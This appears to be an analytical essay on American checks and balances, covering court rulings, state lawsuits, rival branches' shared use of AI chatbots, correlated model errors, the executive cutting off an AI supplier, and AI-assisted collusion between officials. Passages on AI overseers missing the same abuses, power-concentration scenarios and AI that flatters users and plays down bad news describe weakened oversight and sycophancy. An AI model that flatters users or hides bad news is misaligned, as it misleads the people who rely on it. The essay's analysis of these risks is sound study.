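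By the time of the decision, the administration had collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs. According to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it imposed replacement tariffs within hours under a different law. That law caps the rate at 15 percent and requires Congress's consent after 150 days, so the president kept part of his policy but could no longer freely choose the rate or duration.

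The Court gave Trump far more freedom to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, it held by 6 to 3 that he could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without any of the reasons Congress had required. This overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected independent agencies, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had raised the president above "his once-coequal branches", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. But the Court ruled by 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. In a dissent quoted by the ABA Journal, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that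 the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

A respectable argument for the *Slaughter* ruling is that voters choose the president but not trade commissioners, so they know whom to blame if the president controls all the commissioners. Centinel made a similar argument for simple government in 1787. The drawback is that fewer people inside the executive can refuse a president and keep their jobs. In South Korea, such refusals gave the legislature the time it needed.

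Levinson and Pildes had expected judges to defer to a president whom Congress supports, but Congress had only failed to stop the tariffs and the Guard deployments, not approved them, and the Court did not treat its silence as consent. On dismissals, the Court sided with the president against a statute that an earlier Congress had passed. The conservative justices' long-standing views explain these rulings better than party loyalty does. Those views favour reading the president's statutory powers strictly and giving him broad control over the executive branch.

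### Whether officials obeyed

The administration stopped collecting the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, and withdrew the National Guard from Chicago. It complied less reliably with lower courts. In February 2025, in a case brought by states, a judge in Rhode Island found that agencies were still withholding grants after he had ordered them to resume payment. In July the Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, including 57 in which someone had accused officials of defying or evading the court. An accusation is weaker evidence than a judge's finding, and the other 108 cases produced no such accusation.

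Courts have found it difficult to punish officials who disobey them. In March 2025 officials flew more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador after a judge had told them to turn the planes around. The judge found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but an appeals court panel threw out the finding. Hamilton had argued that one reason not to fear the courts was that they depend on the executive to carry out their judgments, but this dependence weakens them when the executive is the losing party.

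### Are the states' suits partisan obstruction?

Republicans say these cases are political. In Fox News' *Republican AGs leader describes states' new role under Trump admin*, Adam Piper of the Republican Attorneys General Association argued that Democrats had lost Congress and were using state lawyers to "undermine" the president's agenda. During Trump's first term, a Republican critic quoted in The Hill's *States sue Trump administration at record pace* attributed the suits to "policy disagreements and political posturing".

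The counts support part of this. Attorneys general sued presidents of the other party 277 times during Trump's first term and Biden's term, and presidents of their own party 12 times. A single election can change a state's legal position. When Jay Jones, a Democrat, became Virginia's attorney general in January 2026, he immediately reviewed which cases the state should join or leave. The suits also help attorneys general advance their careers. Nolette notes that an attorney general gains almost nothing by staying out, while a governor has to worry about losing federal money. He adds that the governors of Michigan and Arizona have been more cautious than attorneys general of their own party.

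Jonathan Adler, a law professor whom Farnsworth and Linford quote, makes a more careful objection: as the suits multiply, states are doing less to protect their interests as states and more to "fly the flag" for a party, and some of the suits damage federalism. A state that asks a court to make a federal agency regulate more, for instance, is asking Washington to limit other states' choices. Nolette told Bloomberg Government that the suits have also made federal policymaking harder, since opponents can try to hold up a policy until the next election. In 2023 six Republican-led states persuaded the Supreme Court to stop Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt, and many borrowers must have seen that as obstruction.

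James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, answers that a president who breaks the law more often will face more lawsuits. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Republican attorneys general looked at the same conduct and did not sue. But a plaintiff with selfish motives can still have a good case, and judges decide whether it is good. The most useful evidence comes from judges appointed by the president's own party. In 2025 the Justice Department began demanding states' complete voter lists, including private details, and it later sued more than 30 states that refused. Democracy Docket's *Most of Trump DOJ’s voter roll losses have come from GOP-appointed judges* reports that the department lost all 15 cases that reached a ruling, and that Trump had appointed six of the 15 judges. The outlet leans Democratic, but its count is easy to check.

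On this evidence, party determines which suits get filed. The courts throw out a fair number of the weak ones, but they cannot rule on suits that nobody files. Twelve states, nearly all led by Republicans, gave the Justice Department their full voter lists. A voter there who objected had no attorney general willing to take the case, even though it might have been a good case.

### State AI laws

Republican and Democratic state officials did unite against Washington over artificial intelligence. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing the ban, and 17 Republican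 governors signed another.

On July 1 the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to drop it once it was sure to lose. That autumn the ban's supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and Congress left it out.

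Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states whose laws they found too burdensome. It could not cancel a state law by itself, and state attorneys general have continued to act against AI companies. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had let people use its models for cyberattacks.

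Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) describes Republican attorneys general as the administration's partners on most subjects, but aligned with Democrats on AI and children's online safety. Weaver, Cease and Kromm (2026), in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, also found that officials of both parties stepped in where the White House had chosen to regulate lightly. A federal ban would have taken a power from every state, whichever party ran it. Many Republicans fought a Republican president over it, which is good evidence that loyalty to an office can still override loyalty to a party.

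But the policy at stake also helped. Several Republican states had passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and Tennessee had one to protect musicians from AI imitations. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who led the effort to remove the ban, was about to run for governor. When Trump froze grants that Congress had approved, Republican states lost money and influence too, but Cronkite News found no Republican attorney general in any of the suits that Arizona had joined. Officials seem to put their state ahead of their party mainly when the policy at stake is also popular with their own voters.

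In December 2025 Indiana's senate rejected a plan for new congressional districts that Trump had demanded to win his party two more seats. Twenty-one of the senate's 40 Republicans voted against the plan, after Trump had threatened to support their primary challengers.

### The 2026 midterms and the next Congress

Corruption was the top concern of the voters who gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, according to PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026), and the party's leaders promised to investigate it. Democrats also gained five attorney general's offices. Miller (2026), in *Raoul says new Democratic AGs will add “bandwidth” to Trump fights*, quotes Kwame Raoul of Illinois saying the new attorneys general will help offices that have been "strained".

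Investigations will probably increase in 2027, since Kriner and Schickler found that divided government raises their number most when the parties are far apart, as they are now. The increase may still look modest, as did the difference Reynolds and Maehr found between the House under Trump and under Biden. The change of target will matter more, because committees that spent two years on Biden will be able to question the people in office. If the hearings reduce Trump's approval, he has less to fear from that than most presidents because he cannot run again, but Republicans who hope to succeed him have more to fear than he does.

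The state lawsuits are a better test of the theories. If attorneys general sue mainly because the other party holds the presidency, they should sue about as often in 2027 as in 2026. If they have been doing a job that Congress neglected, as Nolette suggests, Congress should take over some of that work and the number of suits should fall.

Democrats will have trouble making officials answer. Trump's term has only two years left, less time than the courts spent on Fast and Furious, and his Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt. Congress's strongest leverage is its power to refuse money or offer it in return for answers. But such an offer is worth little if the president can later decide which programs to fund. On September 30, 2026, states sued to stop him from withholding $810 million that Congress had appropriated, according to the Progressive State Leaders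 Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation*. The new majority's bargaining power depends partly on how courts decide cases like that one.

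## 2023–2026: Rival branches using the same AI systems

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *AGI and the division of powers within government*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked who in government would get to use an AI that judged policy better than human analysts and wrote better Supreme Court opinions than the justices. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He asked whether any member of the House could put questions to it, whether the president could call it a weapon and veto other people's access, whether a party that won the presidency and both houses of Congress would have it to itself, and whether Texas would build its own.

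Cowen offered no answers, but he noted that few of these questions arise if everyone can use the same service, as they could with GPT-4 at the time. That has been roughly the case so far. But if an agency, the committee investigating it and the judge hearing the case all consult one model, or several closely related ones, they may overlook the same things and in time come to think alike. Whoever controls the model can also cut them off or see what they ask it.

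### What each branch uses

Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Agencies got many of their chatbots through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for the executive branch. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that the AI company Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches. The price was $1 per agency for one year, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI had made a similar offer for ChatGPT the week before. By the summer of 2026 millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini under such deals, which FedScoop reported were about to expire.

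The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) approved a paid version of ChatGPT for limited use in June 2023, after getting OpenAI to change its legal terms. It has since bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of them now in use, and its staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff draft amendments with these tools, and one subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions for them. House guidance bars chatbots from finalising legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to reporters did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. POPVOX analysed House spending records from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that ChatGPT accounted for about 72 percent of identifiable spending on AI tools. The total was only $157,000,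 and the records do not show Copilot separately.

In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with its official data and promised each employee a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that neither house publishes a list of approved tools, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare Congress's tools with those of the agencies.

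Judges have moved more slowly. LawNext (2026) describes a December 2025 survey to which 112 of 502 randomly chosen federal judges replied. About 62 percent had used AI in their work, but only 22 percent used it weekly or daily. The most common tools were the AI built into the legal database Westlaw (38 percent) and ChatGPT (29 percent). Fewer than 2 percent said they used AI to make decisions. Judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, and several did not know what their clerks were doing with AI.

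Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, put the share of state legislative staff using AI at 20 percent by the end of 2024, with another 40 percent considering it. The share using it is probably much higher now. ChatGPT is used in the agencies, both houses of Congress and some judges' chambers, though no single system dominates all of them.

### Invented citations

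In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out errors. The rulings misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Charles Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded an explanation, and both judges admitted that their staff had drafted the rulings with AI, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that one of Wingate's clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate now has a second person review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cases it cites, while Neals has forbidden his clerks and interns to draft opinions with AI. The court system had issued interim guidance on AI in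 July 2025 but declined to share it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

Wingate's ruling had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out his later injunction against the same law and gave the case to another judge, according to Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026). The invented material in Wingate's orders made a court's check on the state legislature easier to attack, whatever the merits of the law.

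Judges have caught the executive making the same kind of mistake. In July 2026 a Trump-appointed judge rebuked the Justice Department for a filing, probably written with AI, that cited a nonexistent case, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026). Another judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

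Rivalry between offices worked well in these cases because somebody with a reason to look for the error found it. But an invented citation is unusually easy to catch, since anyone can look for the case in a database that is independent of any chatbot. It would be much harder to notice that a summary of 10,000 emails had left out the important one, particularly if the other side's summary came from a similar model and left it out too.

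### When reviewers miss the same thing

Correlated errors are mistakes that several reviewers make together because they rely on a common source. Suppose an inspector general, a congressional committee and a court each review an agency's conduct, and each misses an abuse 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 2.7 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that in half of all cases they share a cause of error, such as the same model's summary of the files, so that they either all miss the abuse or all catch it. The chance that all three miss it becomes

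0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635

or about 16 percent, six times as high. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

| Share of cases with a common cause of error | All three miss the abuse, if each misses 30% | All three miss it, if each misses 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| A quarter | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Half | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Three-quarters | 23.2% | 11.3% |
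| All | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last column assumes that AI halves each reviewer's errors. If three independent reviewers all came to rely completely on one such system, the chance that all three miss the same problem would rise from 2.7 to 15 percent. But human reviewers have seldom been fully independent. In 1942 and 1964, Congress got most of its facts from the military. If the reviewers already share half of their errors, relying completely on one better system would lower the chance slightly, from 16.4 to 15 percent. Whether a shared AI system weakens a check therefore depends on how accurate the system is and how independent the reviewers were beforehand.

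*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

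Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right at least 91 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are worth about 1.4. In the worked example, the share of cases with a common cause is the same thing as the correlation between two reviewers' errors, so 0.56 would put the chance of a joint miss at 18 percent.

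Buying from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as several models from Google did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. They show that the chance of both accepting a false one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

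where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 by one way of reading the models' judgements, but the rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another it rose slightly. The first term depends only on accuracy, so an office that wants fewer shared mistakes may gain as much from a more accurate model as from a different one.

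Very different AI tools overlap less in the errors they make and catch. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had almost no correlation with those of small, freely downloadable ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in astrophysics papers, and found almost no correlation between which faulty citations and numbers two of the best systems caught. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different kinds of AI review, one of them by a different model, together found 57 percent of known errors, more than two reviews of the same kind did. That comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of runs, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

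Some of the measured correlation may only reflect hard questions. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and in some cases it reversed. They also found that this correction can hide similarity between models, because if all the models being compared are alike, any question they all get wrong looks hard. If three offices overlook an abuse, it makes little difference to the public whether the abuse was hard to spot or the offices' models were alike. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since using a different model helps mainly when the models were alike.

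These tests also provide little evidence about political judgement, because they rely on answer keys. They can show that two models both got a chemistry question wrong, but there is no answer key for whether dismissing an official was an abuse of power. Rivals also give their models different instructions. A committee's lawyer asks for the weaknesses in an agency's case, and the agency's lawyer asks for its strengths. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. But when the researchers told some copies to bet against the truth, those copies' errors were negatively correlated with the honest copies' errors. Few officials would give such an extreme instruction, but the result suggests that users can undo much of the similarity, except where the model never mentions a fact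 that both sides need.

### Who can take a tool away

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether the executive could deprive the other branches of an AI tool. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from its purchasing schedule, which state and local governments can also use, and from USAi, a government platform for trying out models. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that GSA also ended the $1 deal that had covered all three branches. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude on military work, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans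 Use of Anthropic Products*.

The courts disagreed about this. On March 26 a federal judge in California paused Trump's order, and GSA restored Anthropic's products. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the later rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In mid-November that ruling still stood, and Anthropic was asking the full court to rehear the case.

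Congress and the courts seem to have lost little, because the $1 deal was not the only way to get Claude. The House has its own budget and approves its own tools, and its staff were still using Claude that summer. One office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that contained the words "Claude responded:".

The Senate's March memo approving chatbots left out Claude. WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was then in dispute with the administration, but the memo, which appears in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, gives no reason for the omission. Claude was also not among the chatbots the Senate had allowed for limited use in 2023, so the Senate may have declined to add Claude rather than withdrawn it. Fewer than 1 percent of the judges in the survey had used Claude.

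A June 12 order went further. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1, so congressional offices that used them presumably lost access for 19 days, like all other users. The offices still had other models, so the practical harm was probably small, but the executive had, without asking Congress, cut off access to a tool that its overseers there could use.

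Trump also signed an executive order that month calling for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The framework's public terms don't give Congress or the courts the same early access. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

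A 30-day lead matters little to a committee preparing a hearing. It would matter much more if companies stopped releasing their best models, as in the situation Cowen imagined, because only those with early access could ever use them. For now, Congress can test the models that companies sell. FedScoop reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack.

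Congress was protected mainly because it buys its own tools. In September 2025 the House was also considering USAi, a platform run by the executive branch, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). If House staff had come to depend on USAi, they would have lost access to Claude there in February 2026 on the president's instructions.

### What a supplier can see

An AI supplier may also hold records of what rival offices ask its systems. A committee's questions to a chatbot could reveal which official the committee suspects, which witness it hopes to surprise and how weak its evidence is. The House banned Copilot in 2024 for fear that House data would leak to unauthorised cloud services, according to Sumability's *House Bans Congressional Use of Microsoft AI Tool Copilot*. The Senate's memo says that whatever staff share with Copilot stays inside Microsoft's secure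 system for government.

Contracts of this kind guard against accidents, but they may not stop a legal demand. In leak investigations that began in 2017, the Justice Department obtained phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff members. It also got court orders that barred some of the phone and email companies from telling them. The records showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. A chatbot's log would show much more, including an investigator's doubts about the case.

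In a closer precedent, Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners worked on computers the agency had provided. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the part of the system reserved for the Senate.

No such case involving a chatbot has come to light, but outsiders would struggle to discover one. The records do exist, and when the health department disabled Claude in February, it told staff it would preserve their user history, according to FedScoop. Some congressional staff also use AI outside their chamber's contracts. In the Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, one Republican aide described putting years of text messages into a personal Claude account. Grassley had a similar worry about the courts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he asked the two judges whether anyone had entered non-public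 case information into an AI tool.

Rivals can also learn about each other without seeing any records. If a subcommittee asks ChatGPT for the hardest questions to put to an agency's director, the agency can ask ChatGPT the same thing and prepare the answers. A committee that takes its questions straight from a model the agency also uses gives up much of whatever surprise it had. That surprise was already limited, because witnesses have always rehearsed and experienced aides can guess most of what a committee will ask.

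### Advice that converges

Offices that first use a model for drafting may later rely on it for judgement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' output was less varied than their training data, in both ordinary text and code. If an agency, a committee and a court all start from a chatbot's list of options, they may all miss any option it leaves out.

A supplier's settings can also influence every user's work in the same way. The House's version of Copilot is set not to criticise parties or politicians. Members who relied on it would struggle to write a report attacking the president's conduct, though the rule may be sensible for official equipment.

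The best available test of whether people absorb models' opinions found no clear effect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies to forecast 568 real events and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably overstates their similarity, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that human forecasters were already answering when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the outcomes.

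The reassurance is weak because the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence from the models as large as Spiro's estimate. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to them than a busy legislative aide has. Before ChatGPT existed, the forecasters' errors already resembled the models' across five subject areas. With only five areas, the resemblance could be chance, but it may mean that the models learned some of their mistakes from people.

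In politics, the clearest signs of convergence are in style. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota who herself uses AI for speeches and bills, told The Washington Post that she had begun to recognise AI-written speeches on the floor. But legislators who give similar speeches may still vote differently. Congress divided closely along party lines over spending and tariffs in 2025 and 2026, even though both parties' staff had been able to consult the same chatbots for years. So far, party loyalty seems to influence legislators' judgement much more than AI does.

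### What rivals already share

Rival offices have always shared sources of information. Judges and the lawyers who appear before them search the same law databases. Agencies and the committees that oversee them use the same census and employment figures. Their lawyers attended the same law schools, and many staff have worked in more than one branch.

Shared facts often strengthen a check. In the Fast and Furious case, the inspector general's published findings helped the judge reject the claim of executive privilege. Without a source that both sides accept, an official can answer any accusation by disputing the facts.

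Caputo argues that AI could help courts and Congress oversee agencies. They often cannot follow an agency's technical reasoning, so they check whether it followed the right procedure. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted that when he got confused, "I go with the agency." A recent change to a single number in the limits on air pollution took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and had a 200-page official explanation. An AI system could help a committee or a judge search that material, find the assumptions the result depends on and examine what would change if they were wrong. Caputo acknowledges that such systems would need testing for each kind of work.

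The comparison with law databases has limits, because a database returns cases and leaves readers to interpret them, while a chatbot also chooses which cases to mention and summarises their overall meaning. A flaw in a chatbot can therefore affect more of a reader's reasoning and is harder for the reader to notice. This is a good reason to keep the original records available and have someone read a sample of them, but a weaker reason for an overseer to avoid AI while the agency it oversees uses it thousands of times.

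Congress has few people to read the files its committees receive. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, told a House subcommittee that the House often takes more than a year to authorise a new tool. She also said that Congress's research service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills to summarise. She asked for $650,000 so that eight of the offices that support Congress could each compare at least two AI platforms before depending on one supplier. Without a shared AI system, nobody would read many of the committees' files, and any abuses recorded in them would go unnoticed.

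## 2024–2026: AI-assisted deals between rivals

A committee that uses AI to read an agency's files could also use it to reach a settlement with the agency that keeps their contents secret. This worry concerns AI with intent alignment, meaning AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants. If every official had such a system, and these systems made agreements easy to find, draft, monitor and enforce, rival offices would settle more of their conflicts. They might settle some of them at the expense of outsiders who have no say.

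For example, a president and a committee chair might each gain 10 from a deal that costs outsiders 50. If secrecy, mistrust and haggling would cost the two of them 25, they won't make the deal. If AI cuts that cost to 5, they will make it and share a net gain of 15, while everyone together is 35 worse off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will keep trading until no mutually beneficial trade is left. The outsiders would pay more than 20 to stop the deal, but there may be millions of them, and each loses too little to make organising a counter-offer worthwhile.

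### Where the argument comes from

The nearest published argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that could fund itself without its citizens' labour would have little incentive to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

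They do not predict that rival offices will collude. Their argument rests mostly on competition, in which states and companies that keep relying on people fall behind those that do not. They also expect that AI might make coordination harder for people, while the worry about collusion assumes that coordination will become easier, at least for officials. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also treats competition as the obstacle, arguing that if people cannot agree to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to agree not to use AI.

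80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways a few people could come to make all the important decisions: using AI to seize institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and eroding other people's ability to understand events and act together. In its invented scenario, officials and AI executives sit on one council, and a president's plan to block a merger fails after the council's models predict economic collapse. The scenario is closer to the problem of a shared supplier than to a bargain between rivals. 80,000 Hours also gives a reason for optimism that Madison would have recognised: most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration because a rival might be the one who benefits.

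*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the risk of collusion most directly. It describes AI tools for negotiating, settling disputes and checking that people keep their promises, and warns that confidential versions could help companies collude against the rest of society or help a small group plot a coup. Forethought still favours speeding up some of these tools, partly because they would also help everyone else organise against such plots.

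Applying any of this to a president and a committee chair requires two further inferences. The first is that easier bargaining would help office-holders more than it helps the people affected by their deals, which is plausible because office-holders are few and already know one another. The second is that office-holders would use it to trade away checks rather than just to pass more laws. That depends on what each rival would gain by using its checks instead of trading them away.

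### Would honest advisers warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, replies that well-aligned AI would help people foresee their loss of power. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether their current course would leave them powerless, and change course if so. There are only dozens of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them cooperate. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

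That should reassure the leaders more than anyone else. If a few dozen powerful people can easily cooperate to save themselves, they can also cooperate at other people's expense. The notes accept that power may become concentrated in this way. For everyone else, the notes suggest AI systems that represent each person's political interests.

Such systems could help if companies sell candid ones and people listen to them. The notes describe how customers might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down bad news. A warning also does little unless people can act on it together. In Cason and Mui's experiments, rulers took from a player less often when the two potential resisters could exchange private messages. AI could carry such messages among far more people.

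One question in a response from the paper's side, published with the notes, is whom government AI would be aligned to. If it served institutions rather than the people who run them, officials could keep their titles but lose their influence, as British monarchs did. Another commenter objected that those monarchs gave up power under threat of violence, and that Charles I was beheaded. Whom the AI serves also matters for collusion, because a system that served a chair would help the chair trade away a subpoena, while one that served the House as an institution might advise against it.

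### What AI can and cannot make cheaper

AI would probably help colluders most with finding a partner. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) describes an earlier system that predicted individual legislators' votes with 91.8 percent accuracy. A president's staff could use something similar to decide which senators to approach.

Easier search could also change the terms of a deal. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) links fairer divisions to the difficulty of working out which partners are weak enough to accept little. If AI did that work, a leader might form a bare majority with the members who would accept the least and leave everyone else with nothing.

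Mistrust is harder to remove. Forethought imagines an AI auditor that inspects one side's confidential records, answers the questions both sides agreed on, and then deletes the data. A chair could use one to confirm that an agency had awarded a promised contract. But Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet. AI can also make secrecy harder. A deal that two people once made over dinner would leave a written record if they used AI to negotiate it, and someone could leak or subpoena that record.

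Enforcing a deal is harder still, because no court will order a legislator to drop an inquiry as promised. Politicians avoid this problem by putting both halves of a bargain into one bill. When one half has to come later, the side that owes it can still break its promise, and AI can only report the breach.

Bargainers also have reasons to mislead a mediator. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. Similarly, a chair who privately knows how much a scandal would help at the next election has a reason to exaggerate that benefit and demand more in return for a deal. A better mediator may reduce failed deals but cannot eliminate them while bargainers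 keep such information private.

Finally, only one party can win an office. If two parties compete for the presidency, anything that raises one party's chance of winning by five points lowers the other's by five, so no deal can improve both parties' chances.

### Where incumbents already agree

However, two incumbents from rival parties can both gain even when their parties cannot. Suppose two neighbouring districts are each split evenly between the parties, with a Democrat holding one and a Republican holding the other. If the incumbents swap voters until the Democrat's district is 60 percent Democratic and the Republican's is 60 percent Republican, each party can still expect one seat, but both incumbents are much safer and voters in both districts lose a competitive election.

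California's legislature did this on a large scale in 2001. Democrats controlled the state government and could have tried to win more seats, but they agreed with Republicans on a map that protected incumbents of both parties. Democratic members of Congress reportedly paid the consultant who drew it $20,000 each. "Twenty thousand is nothing to keep your seat," said one of them, Loretta Sanchez. Over the next five elections, a seat changed party in only one of the state's 265 House contests. Latino groups sued over how the map divided their voters, and lost.

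In *Gerrymandering and Political Cartels* (2002), Samuel Issacharoff compared parties that agree on maps protecting their incumbents to companies dividing up a market. Nathaniel Persily replied in *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses* (2002) that these maps tend to treat the parties more fairly than maps drawn by one party, and that they keep experienced representatives in office. Persily is right that a one-party map can be worse, but an incumbent who cannot lose has less reason to listen to voters.

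The arrangement did not last. In 2010, California's voters gave a citizens' commission the job of drawing congressional districts. In 2025, after Texas Republicans redrew their map to gain up to five seats, Californians approved a temporary map meant to gain Democrats the same number. Once control of the House seemed to depend on a few districts, a party that protected the other's incumbents risked losing the majority.

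Ballot-access rules can protect both major parties without any bargain between them. Since 1943 Georgia has required most minor-party candidates for the U.S. House to collect signatures from 5 percent of the district's registered voters, and none has ever qualified that way for a regular election. Democrats passed the law, and Republicans kept it when they took over the legislature.

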